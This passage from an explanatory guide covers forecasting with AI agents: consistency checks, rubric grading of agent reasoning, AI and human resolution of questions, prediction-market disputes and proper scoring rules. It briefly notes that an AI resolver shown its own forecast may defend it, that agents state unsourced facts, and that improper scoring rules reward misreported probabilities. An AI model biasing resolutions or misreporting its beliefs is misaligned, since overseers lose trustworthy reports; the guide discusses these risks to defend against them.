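She has to set up the check carefully, or she may find violations that aren't there. The second question must be the exact opposite of the first. "More than 90%" isn't the opposite of "fewer than 90%", because with exactly 9,000 units accepted both questions would resolve no. She should put each question to a fresh session, since an agent that can see its earlier 30% will answer 70%. She should also compare medians rather than single runs, because her three runs on the original question ranged from 17% to 34%, so a gap of 15 points between two single runs may only be noise.

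### What coherence says about accuracy

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tested whether forecasters with fewer violations also turn out to be more accurate. It measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market that starts at the forecaster's probabilities. For an event at p and its opposite at q, the measure is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

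which is zero when p + q = 1. The researchers counted a check as failed at 0.01 or more, roughly the value for answers of 50% and 60%. The supplier's 30% and 85% give 0.033.

Researchers applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasters built from eight 2024 models. They excluded forecasters that did worse than guessing and compared each remaining forecaster's violations with its later Brier score. Violations of the conditional check tracked the scores most closely, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters with more violations tended to score slightly better.

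Part of the correlation may reflect that better models do better at everything. Error rates on a general-knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, though less strongly than the conditional check did. These correlations also compare forecasters, so they suggest that a buyer could use conditional checks to choose between two agents, but they don't show whether this 30% is a good forecast.

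Those models are now obsolete, but newer models' forecasts still break the rules. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. Its mean squared error on negation was 0.047, equivalent to a gap of about 22 percentage points on every pair. The gap also depends on how researchers extract the probability. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the average negation gap for Qwen3.8-27B was 0.293 when the probability came from the model's first word and 0.122 when the model stated a number.

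Incoherent answers can't all be right, so one option is to adjust them until they are consistent. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to do this. Their own method generates related questions, has the forecaster answer each, and gives the answers and the reasoning behind them to a smaller model trained to revise them together.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums | Change in violations of nesting |
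|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Adjusting the answers mathematically until they fit | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Asking an untrained model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

(Sums cover probabilities that should add up to 1. Nesting covers cases such as a shortfall below 80%, which can't be likelier than one below 90%.)

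The untrained model produced perfectly coherent forecasts that were less accurate than the forecasts it started with. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The written reasoning therefore contains useful information that the probabilities lack, even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the forecaster reached them. A buyer who can't train a model can still average ten runs, which gave about 70% of the gain in accuracy.

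A forecaster that answers 50% to every question is useless, but it passes the negation check because its answers to a question and its opposite always add up to 100%. Its Brier score is always 0.25. It fails the conditional check, because 50% × 50% is 25%, and it answers 50% when asked whether two events will both happen. A forecaster that treated unrelated events as independent coin tosses, and so answered 25% to that question, would pass both checks, but its answers would still contain no information about suppliers.

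Training a forecaster for accuracy looks more promising than training it for consistency. Andrews notes that when Chandak and colleagues trained their forecaster on outcomes, its consistency violations fell, even though they hadn't trained it to be consistent.

### Grading the work instead of the answer

An agent can give coherent answers based on an invented fact, or forecast something slightly different from what the buyer asked. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a grading scheme to detect such errors before the outcome is known. A language model reads part of the agent's searches and reasoning and scores 15 criteria from 0 to 2, such as whether the agent checked that its evidence was current and whether it gave a basis for the size of the probability. Some errors set the grade to −1 regardless of the other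 scores, including stating a fact that the judge can't trace to a source and drifting from the event or period that the question specifies.

One agent in the study had to forecast whether Airbnb shares would reach $188 in the week of 31 August 2026. It found a daily high of $189.33 and answered 98%. It later noticed that the rules counted only prices after the market was created, which might exclude that high, and that traders favoured no. It lowered its final forecast to 45%, and the answer was no. The 98% forecast used a real price and sound arithmetic, but it answered a question with a different starting date.

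Chai and colleagues looked at 150 runs on 30 live Polymarket questions and found that runs with such errors got the outcome right about as often as runs without them. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. The errors may instead have done little harm on those questions, and thirty questions are too few to settle which reading is right. If the errors did little harm, the grades would be less valuable to someone who only wants an accurate forecast.

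Their training results favour the first reading, but the evidence is mixed. They trained a model on the grades alone, without using outcomes, and its Brier score on 229 ForecastBench questions improved from 0.192 to 0.151. A different training algorithm reached only 0.176 with the same grades. When the agent worked in one long session with a single grade at the end, the algorithm that had done best barely helped. On 126 Polymarket questions, the best trained model scored 0.147, worse than the market's 0.134.

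The buyer can check each forecast for the two most serious errors, which are claims that the sources don't contain and reasoning that departs from the question's wording. She can give a different model the agent's rationale, along with the exact question and the text of the retrieved pages from her log, and ask it to list every instance of either error. If the agent discusses late deliveries when the question is about accepted units, or stops at 31 March instead of 10 April, she should discard that run's forecast. Someone should verify what the model flags, because it can misread a page as easily as the forecaster can. The check also won't catch false claims that come from the pages themselves.

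If she discards a run and orders another, both stay in the log, with the reason for discarding the first.

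## Deciding what happened, and settling ambiguous cases

On Monday 12 April 2027, the financial controller exports the goods-received ledger and has to decide how the supplier question resolved. With good criteria, this is usually routine. When the answer is unclear, a resolver without a fixed procedure tends to start from what everyone at the firm already believes and then interpret the criteria to match.

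### The resolver's procedure

A resolver can guard against this by taking the steps in a fixed order:

1. Read the criteria before any news about the event, and write down what would count as yes and what as no.
2. Open the source that the criteria name, on the date they give.
3. Save a copy of what it shows, with the time and any searches that led there.
4. Turn to the fallback only if the named source has failed in the way the criteria describe.
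5. Record yes, no, ambiguous or annulled, together with the clause that decided it.

Reading the criteria first matters most, because the controller has probably spent March hearing the production manager complain about the supplier. If she decides what "accepted" means before she looks at the numbers, she can't choose a meaning to fit the answer her colleagues expect. She should also ignore any background notes attached to the question. Metaculus resolves questions by the criteria alone, except in rare cases where the criteria make no sense without the background, and if the two conflict, the criteria take precedence.

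The evidence for a resolution should be good enough to convince a hostile reader. Bosse and colleagues told their AI resolver to write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost a lot of money on the question and was looking for a loophole. The resolver had to list every link and every search query verbatim. It also had to imagine that it had made one subtle mistake and say where. A person resolving a question can follow the same instructions, and whoever checks the resolution then knows which step to check first.

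If a source disappears, Metaculus replaces it with the nearest equivalent unless the question forbids this. The controller doesn't have to choose a replacement herself, because the buyer wrote a fallback. Metaculus also sometimes reverses a resolution that was wrong on the information available at the time. If the controller has to reverse one, she logs it like any other correction.

### The supplier's last delivery

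Suppose the ledger shows 8,700 of the 10,000 units as accepted by 30 March. A lorry brings 600 more on Wednesday 31 March, the final day of the quarter. Inspectors clear the backlog on Saturday 3 April, accepting 150 of these units and rejecting the other 450. The supplier sends nothing else before the deadline.

The question resolves yes because 8,850 units, or 88.5%, were accepted by 10 April. The purchasing department can still say that 9,300 units, or 93%, arrived within the quarter, but the buyer reworded her question to avoid this argument, so the controller needs only the number accepted by the deadline.

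A small change in the facts would reverse the answer. If 200 replacements had arrived on Thursday 8 April and the inspectors had accepted them on Friday, the count would have been 9,050 and the question would have resolved no. Acceptance on Monday 12 April would have come after the Saturday night deadline, so the question would have resolved yes. The deadline is arbitrary, as all deadlines are, but the agent knew it when it gave its 30% forecast.

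### Ambiguous and annulled questions

Metaculus uses two labels for questions that can't resolve yes or no. It resolves a question as ambiguous when it's unclear what happened, for example because reports conflict or nobody published the information. It annuls a question when what happened is clear but the criteria either don't cover it or rely on an assumption that failed. Until April 2023 it called both cases ambiguous. Metaculus scores neither, so the label doesn't affect forecasters' results. Its purpose is to show question writers whether they need better evidence or better wording.

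Suppose a software fault leaves two versions of the buyer's ledger, one with 8,850 accepted units and the other with 9,050, and nobody can tell which is right. The result is ambiguous because the facts are missing, even though everyone understands the question. Now suppose instead that the firm closed its production line in early January, before any units arrived, and cancelled every order. The fine print removes cancelled units from both counts, which leaves zero accepted out of zero due. The controller has to annul the question because 0/0 is not a percentage, even though the facts are known.

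The buyer's fine print also requires annulling the question if both the ledger and the inspectors' notes are missing, a case that Metaculus would call ambiguous. The controller should follow the fine print and log the reason.

Metaculus warns about questions that have no clear way to resolve "no". Suppose the buyer asks whether the supplier has secretly offered her designs to a competitor. A leaked email would resolve the question "yes", but nothing could prove that the supplier had made no such offer. If the controller annuls every such question for which no email turns up, only those that resolved "yes" will remain in the log.

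### AI systems as resolvers

Resolving questions carefully is slow. The expert whom Bosse and colleagues hired averaged 13 minutes a question, even with AI assistance, and took up to 55 on the hardest. At that average, all 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours.

In January 2026, three AI agents with web access, all running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, resolved each question separately. One used a different prompt from the other two. When all three agreed, their answer was final. They disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%), which an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then decided. When two of the Gemini agents had agreed, Opus chose their answer 74% of the time.

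The expert checked a random sample of 100 resolutions and found four errors. One yes should have been a no, one no should have been a yes, and two questions should have been annulled. Using the same method as for their annulment rate, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The agents answered 95 of the 97 sound questions correctly but identified only one of the three unsound ones. They annulled five questions in the full set. If the expert's 3% annulment rate held throughout, they should have annulled about 45, and even the lower end of the interval for that rate implies 16. All five annulments came from Opus. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, which Bosse and colleagues attribute to their habit of trusting search snippets without checking whether the criteria allow the source. Opus saw only the questions on which the Gemini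 agents disagreed, so it could not annul any others.

Agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that their answers are correct. The two agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently prompted agent on 100 or more. If rewording the prompt reveals at least 30 more disagreements, using a different model would probably reveal more.

The agents also tended to treat an empty search as proof that nothing had happened. This is reasonable for a major event such as an American attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported. But one question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, under particular executive orders, by the end of 2025. The press doesn't report every addition, and the Gemini agents got the answer wrong.

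Let p be the probability that the event happened, judged before the search, and r the probability that the search would find a report of it if it had. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that it happened is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

As an invented example, suppose the probability p that the event happened is 30% before the search. If the search would catch the event 99% of the time, an empty result lowers the probability to 0.4%, and the resolver can safely answer no. If it would catch the event only 30% of the time, the probability is still 23%, so the resolver has to go to the sanctions list itself and count the dated entries.

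Bosse and colleagues found that most agents struggled with search forms, pages that load their content after a click, and figures deep in long PDFs. The agents could usually find the information elsewhere, but they sometimes misread the second-hand version.

Resolving a question late can also cause problems, because the evidence may have changed. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road-safety grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December 2025, and by January the page could have been different. The Gemini agents resolved the question from a "last updated" date on the current page that fell inside the window, although that date shows only that someone edited the page. Depending on its prompt, Opus either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found copies from the right weeks in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.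 Saving the page on the resolution date would remove the need for an archive.

These models date from late 2025, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes, though they will still have to deal with search forms and changing pages. The ledger question hardly needs an agent, but a buyer who does use AI resolvers should choose at least two different models and tell them that annulment is an acceptable answer. She should then have a person check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, since a wrong resolution also makes the forecaster's score wrong. For the set of 1,499, checking the 131 disagreements by hand would have taken about 28 hours.

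### Disputed questions in 2026

Failures of resolution criteria are easy to see in prediction markets, because traders who lose money on a bad resolution complain loudly. A contract in these markets usually pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price serves as a probability.

On 1 June 2026 Strategy, a company that accumulates bitcoin, disclosed that it had sold some during the previous week. Polymarket's contract on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May was still open for trading. According to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished, a 20-year-old student named Hunter Guo bought thousands of yes contracts. Polymarket then stated in a note that the news had to be public by 11:59 p.m. on 31 May. The 1,838 accounts that had bet on yes lost a total of $3.8 million, including $35,000 of Guo's.

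The deadline clause failed because it set a date for the sale but not for the evidence. Experienced traders defended the decision, saying that Polymarket had refused late information before and that some contracts might never settle if late information could always count. The second point is a good reason to have a cutoff for evidence, but the rules should have stated it. Guo's reading fits the words he quoted better than Polymarket's does. Trading should also have closed before the disclosure, but Polymarket keeps it open while an outcome is in dispute.

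The word "officially" made Kalshi's question "Who will officially lead Venezuela on June 1?" ambiguous. The question opened in January 2026, after American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, and most traders backed Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president. On 15 April Kalshi announced that if the contracts expired that day, Maduro would win. He was in jail in New York, but Venezuelan state institutions still recognised him as the "constitutional president". The price of contracts on Rodríguez crashed. A trader had told a Kalshi employee on 17 March, about a month before the announcement, that it wasn't clear who met the criteria.

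In February, traders on both platforms bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl. She danced and mouthed lyrics in the halftime show but had no microphone. Adams (2026), in *It's Not On The House*, an article for the law firm Steptoe, puts the trading volume at about $57 million. Polymarket counted her presence on stage as a performance and resolved yes. Kalshi's rules excluded anyone who danced without singing or playing an instrument, but Kalshi couldn't establish whether she had sung. It used a clause that gives it discretion in unclear cases and paid everyone the last traded price, 74 cents for no and 26 cents for yes. Cohen (2026) reported in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* that at least one trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets.

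Polymarket had trouble settling its market because it hadn't defined "perform". Kalshi had defined the word but had no source for whether somebody sang, which is closer to what Metaculus would call ambiguous. Paying out at the last price is a tolerable way to divide money, but a forecast log must not do the same, because the forecast would be treated as the outcome it was meant to predict.

That spring Polymarket also had a contract on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a ceasefire. Israel agreed a truce with the Lebanese government instead, and traders argued over whether this counted, because the criteria hadn't made clear who had to agree. Polymarket sends such disputes to UMA, an outside service whose token holders vote, with larger holdings carrying more weight. Another Journal article in Mint reported that 87% of the tokens went to the view that the truce covered Hezbollah.

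One more sentence in the rules could have settled each of these questions:

| Question | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Strategy's bitcoin | The sale must take place by 31 May, according to anything that Strategy discloses by 30 June. |
| Venezuela's leader | The leader is the person whom a named public list of heads of state shows for Venezuela on 1 June. |
| Cardi B | Singing counts only if her live voice is audible in the broadcast. If this is unclear, the answer is no. |
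| Israel and Hezbollah | A truce with the Lebanese government counts only if Hezbollah publicly accepts it. |

These sentences are easy to write after the fact. A question writer could have foreseen the gap between a company's sale and its disclosure, but few would have planned for Cardi B mouthing the words. The wording for her question therefore ends with a default answer, because a writer who can't foresee an odd case can still decide in advance how the question resolves when the evidence is unclear.

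### How common disputes are

A Polymarket spokeswoman told the Journal that only 0.2% of the platform's contracts go to a UMA vote. But the number of disputes has grown. By May 2026, more than 1,150 contracts had led to disputes that year, more than in all of 2025. Bloomberg's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* counted nearly 2,000 disputed contracts over a year, including 230 in April, up from 79 six months earlier.

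These counts are hard to reconcile with the company's percentage. If 2,000 disputes were 0.2% of a year's contracts, Polymarket would have about a million contracts a year. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), a study by a data collective, found that only 435,672 markets had settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. The company may be counting contracts differently, or its listings may have grown very fast.

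The share of contracts also understates the problem because disputes are more common where more money is at stake. April's 230 disputed contracts had attracted over $1 billion in trading, or more than $4 million each, while ACDC's total of $54.4 billion averages about $125,000 per market. The comparison is rough because trading has grown over the years, but a 35-fold gap is large. Traders have more reason to dispute big markets, and popular subjects such as wars are hard to define. The 0.2% figure is therefore not a good estimate of the chance that a buyer's own important question will turn out to be unclear.

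American regulators have started to consider how contracts are worded. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed on 12 June and open for comment until 27 July, sets out how the commission would decide whether certain contracts are against the public interest. The factors include whether the settlement criteria are "clear, objective, and publicly verifiable" and whether the exchange can handle disputes. No single factor would be decisive, and the test would apply only to contracts involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. Appointments to political office would generally fall outside it, so it probably wouldn't have applied to the Venezuela question. According to a summary by the law firm Proskauer, the proposal treats contracts on war and terrorism as especially vulnerable because reliable information is scarce during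 the events.

Only the buyer's colleagues and her auditor need to check her ledger, so it doesn't matter that the public can't verify it.

### The text or the intent

Suppose a clerk books a pallet of 200 units twice. The ledger shows 9,050 units as accepted on 10 April, but the warehouse has received only 8,850 good ones, and nobody notices the error until May. Under the question's terms, later corrections don't count, so it resolves no, even though the buyer wanted to know whether she would have the parts she needed and she did not have them.

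The best argument for following the text of a question is that forecasters answered the question as written. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a contract. If two people read the criteria carefully and one resolves the question in a way the other could not have expected, someone gets a poor score through no fault of their own. Resolvers are also more likely to notice an error when they dislike the result. A controller who may correct the ledger whenever it seems wrong will probably check it more closely in quarters when it makes her department look bad.

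The best argument for following a question's intent is that buyers want to know what will happen, and a typing error can make the literal answer differ from what happened. If an agent predicted a shortfall and the production line did stop, but the forecast is logged as wrong, the buyer may drop a good agent. A sensible person who knows why the buyer asked will often reach a better answer than someone who applies the rules literally.

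But forecasters then have to predict the resolver's decision as well as the event, as they would with Gil's trusted person. In June 2026, traders on Polymarket disputed whether an announced agreement between the United States and Iran met the requirement for a "permanent peace deal". Finance Magnates' *Inside the Prediction Markets* puts the trading volume at more than $345 million. The contracts stayed open during the dispute, so traders could bet on how UMA's token holders would vote (Finance Magnates, *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*). The price was therefore a forecast of that vote rather than of the chance of peace.

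For a private log, a reasonable compromise is to follow clear wording even when the result is silly, and to use the intent only to choose between readings that the wording allows. The question about the duplicated pallet then resolves no, with a note in the log, and the buyer allows for corrections in her next question. This does little harm if clerical errors are rare. To choose between readings, the resolver can use the buyer's reason for asking, which she logged before anyone knew the outcome. Relying on that entry keeps the resolver from inventing a convenient purpose later.

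### Clarifying a question midway

A clarification is a note on how to read the criteria, issued after people have made forecasts. Leaving the wording alone protects everyone who relied on it. Todd Snyder, an investment banker and former gaming regulator, told the Journal that a market whose terms traders can't rely on is "a rigged casino". Leaving the wording alone also removes a way to profit from bad drafting. The trader who flagged the problem in Kalshi's Venezuela question had announced "a serious mispricing opportunity" on the company's forum the day before.

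Kalshi replies that nobody can use such reports to their advantage, because they can't predict what a clarification will say. But traders can profit on average without being certain, for example by paying 10 cents for a contract that has a 30% chance of a clarification that makes it worth nearly a dollar.

The case for clarifying is that somebody will have to settle the ambiguity eventually, and an early decision gives forecasters time to adjust. Until 15 April, the price of a Rodríguez contract reflected both the probability that she would still be in charge in June and the probability that Kalshi would count her as the official leader. Kalshi's note at least came more than six weeks before the date in the question. Polymarket's note on Strategy came after the deadline had passed and the sale was public, when it could only affect who got paid.

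Metaculus takes a middle position on clarifying questions after they open. It is most willing to clarify a question that opened recently, has contradictory criteria, or can be made more detailed without much change in meaning. Otherwise it often annuls the question or resolves it as ambiguous. It also requires stronger evidence from people who complain about unclear criteria only after a question has closed, which encourages them to complain early.

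A buyer who clarifies her own question can bias the result without meaning to, even though no one has bet on it. Suppose she realises on 1 February that her inspectors sometimes accept parts "subject to rework", and that she hasn't specified whether these count. If no such parts have arrived, she can add a dated note and ask the agent for a new forecast. But if by late March 400 units are waiting for rework and the count is close to 9,000, the note would decide the answer, so she should leave the wording alone and let the controller handle the case. When she does add a note, the old forecast can stand if the agent had already assumed the same reading in its rationale. If the agent had assumed the opposite, she should annul the old question and open a new one.

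### Who should decide

UMA's token holders can vote on contracts in which they have money. The Journal linked at least 60% of active voters over the past year to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome of more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held over half of the votes, and Bloomberg reports that nine wallets effectively control the most contested bets.

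A voter known as Scout, who admitted trading in disputed contracts while he helped to decide them, gave the Journal the best argument for this arrangement. He said voters with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, while those with money in it do the research. He may be right about the effort, but a trader who holds yes contracts gains from a yes ruling whether or not it is correct, so the extra research will mostly go into arguments for yes. The foundation that oversees UMA says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints come from a few people who lost. Polymarket says a vote avoids giving all the power to a single decision-maker, though the concentration of tokens weakens that defence.

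UMA also fines voters who end up in the minority, to push them towards the correct answer. This works if each voter expects the others to be right. Suppose a voter is sure that the answer is no but thinks there is a 60% chance that the largest token holders will swing the result to yes. She then faces a 60% chance of a fine if she votes no and a 40% chance if she votes yes, so it is safer to vote for the answer she believes is wrong. Unanimity among such voters is therefore poor evidence that they have read the contract correctly.

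The buyer avoided most of this by naming a resolver from outside purchasing, the controller. She is a good choice only if nobody judges her on the supplier's performance. Ideally she also doesn't know the forecast, because if she has seen "30%" she may be tempted to show that the agent was right. Metaculus lets people resolve their own private questions but doesn't count those questions towards their overall scores. For its most important questions, it names an individual or a panel in the criteria to make the final decision.

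The conflict is easy to miss when an AI system resolves the question, since the system has no money at stake. An agent that sees its own forecast may defend it, and one that doesn't may still misread the criteria the same way when forecasting and when resolving. Bosse and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to resolve their questions, and it was also the best forecaster they tested on them. It may well have deserved first place, as the expert found only two wrong yes-or-no answers in 100. Using a different model to resolve the questions would still have removed the doubt, and a buyer can do this for almost nothing.

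### A rule for a private log

The buyer can paste the following text under the criteria of every question she asks:

The named resolver is someone who did not make the forecast, has not seen it, and gains nothing from either answer. The resolver reads the criteria first, then the named source, and saves a copy of the source. The resolver follows clear wording even if the result looks odd. If the wording allows two readings, the resolver picks the one that fits the decision recorded in the log, and annuls the question if that does not settle it. If the facts are missing, the result is ambiguous unless the criteria give another instruction. Anyone may clarify the wording, but only while nobody can tell which answer the change would favour.

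## Scoring resolved forecasts

Once the financial controller has counted 8,850 accepted units and recorded a yes, the buyer can score the agent's two forecasts, 30% in January and 55% in February. She named the Brier score in her log beforehand. The choice of formula matters too, because some obvious ones give a forecaster a reason to report a probability it doesn't believe.

### The Brier score

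Let q be the reported probability of a yes, and let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The Brier score is

(q − y)².

The score for each question runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst, and the score for a whole record is the average over its questions.

Brier introduced the formula in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), written at the US Weather Bureau. He worried that forecasters were "playing the system", because they often found it easier to work out which forecast would earn a good score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score. Figures from two reports are therefore comparable only if both use the same version.

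It takes one line of algebra to show that the Brier score does what he wanted. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when q = p, so it does best by reporting its belief. Exaggerating worsens the expected score by the square of the exaggeration, which is 0.01 for an agent that believes the probability is 30% but reports 40%.

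In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule "proper" if no other forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's honest one, and "strictly proper" if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper.

### Formulas that give the wrong incentive

Squaring removes an incentive to exaggerate that would exist if the buyer simply gave the agent the probability it assigned to whatever happened. Under that simpler rule, a 30% forecast earns 0.3 after a yes and 0.7 after a no. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a die. Someone who honestly gives a six a 17% chance averages 0.72 points, while someone who claims 5% averages 0.80.

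For the supplier, an agent that believes 30% and reports q can expect

0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 0. The agent would do best to report that a shortfall is impossible, and the buyer would turn down a contract that was worth signing.

Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, has a milder fault. An agent that believes an event has a 30% chance will be right 70% of the time whether it reports 1%, 30% or 49%. Gneiting and Raftery classify this rule as proper but not strictly proper, because no false report has a better expected score than the honest one, but some have the same score. Accuracy therefore cannot help the buyer choose between an agent that reports 10% and one that reports 30%, although those forecasts lead to opposite decisions about her contract.

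### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster gave yes a probability of q, the score is ln q when the question resolves yes and ln(1 − q) when it resolves no. The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

Gneiting and Raftery trace the logarithmic score back at least to *Rational Decisions*, a 1952 paper reprinted as Good (1992), which suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero at p and negative above it. The score is therefore strictly proper, because only a forecast of p maximizes the expected score.

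The two scores differ most when a confident forecaster is wrong.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | −0.001 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 70% | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | minus infinity |

A forecaster that moves from 99% to 99.9% raises its log score by only 0.009 if it is right, and lowers it by 2.3 if it is wrong. The same move worsens its Brier score by less than 0.02 if it is wrong. A forecaster that gives 0% to something that happens gets a log score of minus infinity, however good the rest of its record is. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

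The choice between them should depend on the decisions that the forecasts are for. The buyer acts above 20% because the standby contract costs a fifth of the loss it prevents. Other decisions have other thresholds, so let protection cost a fraction c of the loss, and suppose she buys it whenever the forecast q is above c. Compared with someone who knew the outcome, she wastes c if she buys protection and nothing happens. If she doesn't buy it and the event happens, she is worse off by 1 − c. Averaged over all values of c from 0 to 1, the cost of the forecast is

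∫ (1 − c) dc from q to 1 = (1 − q)²/2 if the event happens, and

∫ c dc from 0 to q = q²/2 if it does not.

These are half the Brier score, so that score suits someone whose thresholds could be anywhere. Gneiting and Raftery's review shows that the log score corresponds to weighting each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

A firm that insures against rare disasters has good reason to use the log score, since 1% and 0.1% are very different forecasts to an insurer. Metaculus prefers it for forecasting consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. The buyer's threshold is 20% and she has logged few forecasts, so the Brier score is the better choice for her, as it doesn't let one overconfident forecast ruin a whole year's record.

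The log score also makes it easy to compare two forecasters. If one gave an event a 70% chance and the other gave it 60%, and the event happens, their log scores differ by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154. This is the logarithm of the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds favoring the first forecaster over the second. The sum of these differences over many questions is the logarithm of the product of the factors.

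### Scoring the supplier forecasts

With a yes, the January forecast scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 and the February forecast scores (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025. The buyer may also want a single score for the question. Metaculus uses a time-average, in which each forecast counts for as long as it stands. The 30% stood for 42 days, from 4 January to 15 February, and the 55% for another 45, to the end of March:

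(42 × 0.49 + 45 × 0.2025)/87 = 0.341.

Time-averaging rewards a forecaster for updating soon after the news changes. If the buyer had waited until 1 March to get the 55% forecast, the average would have been 0.388. Late updates have little effect, so a move to 99% on the last day of March would have improved the average by only about 0.002.

That is sensible for Metaculus, whose forecasters decide when to update. The buyer's agent forecasts only when she asks, so the 0.341 depends partly on her six-week wait, which isn't the agent's fault. She should judge the agent by the two separate scores, and to compare it with another agent she should ask both for forecasts at the same times. Only the 0.49 is relevant to her January decision, because the 30% forecast was the only one she had when she signed.

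Time-averaging can also make a proper score improper if a question ends early. Suppose a question runs from January to March and asks whether a supplier will file for insolvency. The supplier's bank will decide on a loan at the end of January. If the bank refuses, the supplier will file at once; otherwise it won't file that quarter. The agent gives refusal a 20% chance.

If the buyer averages only over the days before the question resolves, a yes ends it in January and the January forecast is the whole average. After a no, the same forecast is only a third of the average, because two months of easy 0% forecasts follow. In January the agent therefore wants to minimise

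0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8 × q²/3,

and the best report is 43%, more than twice what it believes.

Metaculus prevents this by counting the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zeros in the average, so a forecaster can be right and still get a small score. The buyer can give those days any fixed Brier score, such as 0.25, as long as it doesn't depend on the forecast.

### Calibration, refinement and uncertainty

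An average Brier score doesn't reveal why a forecaster did well or badly. To find out, the buyer can sort the forecasts into groups, or "bins", of similar probability. Let N be the number of forecasts, nₖ the number in bin k, fₖ their average probability, oₖ the share of them that resolved yes, and ō the share of yes answers in the whole record. Bosse and colleagues then split the score as follows:

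Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The sum containing fₖ measures calibration, and it is zero if each bin's average forecast equals the share of its questions that resolved yes. The subtracted sum measures refinement, which grows as the bins' shares of yes answers move away from the overall share. The last term, uncertainty, is the score of someone who forecast the overall share of yes answers on every question, and it is the same for every forecaster.

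Suppose an agent assigns a 20% probability to each of ten events and 60% to each of another ten. One event in the first bin and seven in the second happen, so the observed frequencies are 10% and 70%. Each bin's forecast is 10 points from its observed frequency, so the calibration term is 0.1² = 0.01. Overall, eight of the twenty events happened, or 40%. Each bin's frequency is 30 points from that, so the refinement term is 0.3² = 0.09. The uncertainty term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16.

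Bosse and colleagues applied the formula, with ten bins, to five models' forecasts on their 1,499 generated questions. Of these questions, 29.2% resolved yes, so uncertainty was 0.292 × 0.708 = 0.207.

| Model making the forecast | Brier score | Calibration (lower is better) | Refinement (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
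| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, 0.013 − 0.085 + 0.207 = 0.135, which differs from the 0.134 only because of rounding and variation within bins. Perfect calibration would have improved its score only to about 0.12. The models, all from 2025, differed mainly in refinement. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but scored worse overall because it was worse at telling which events would happen.

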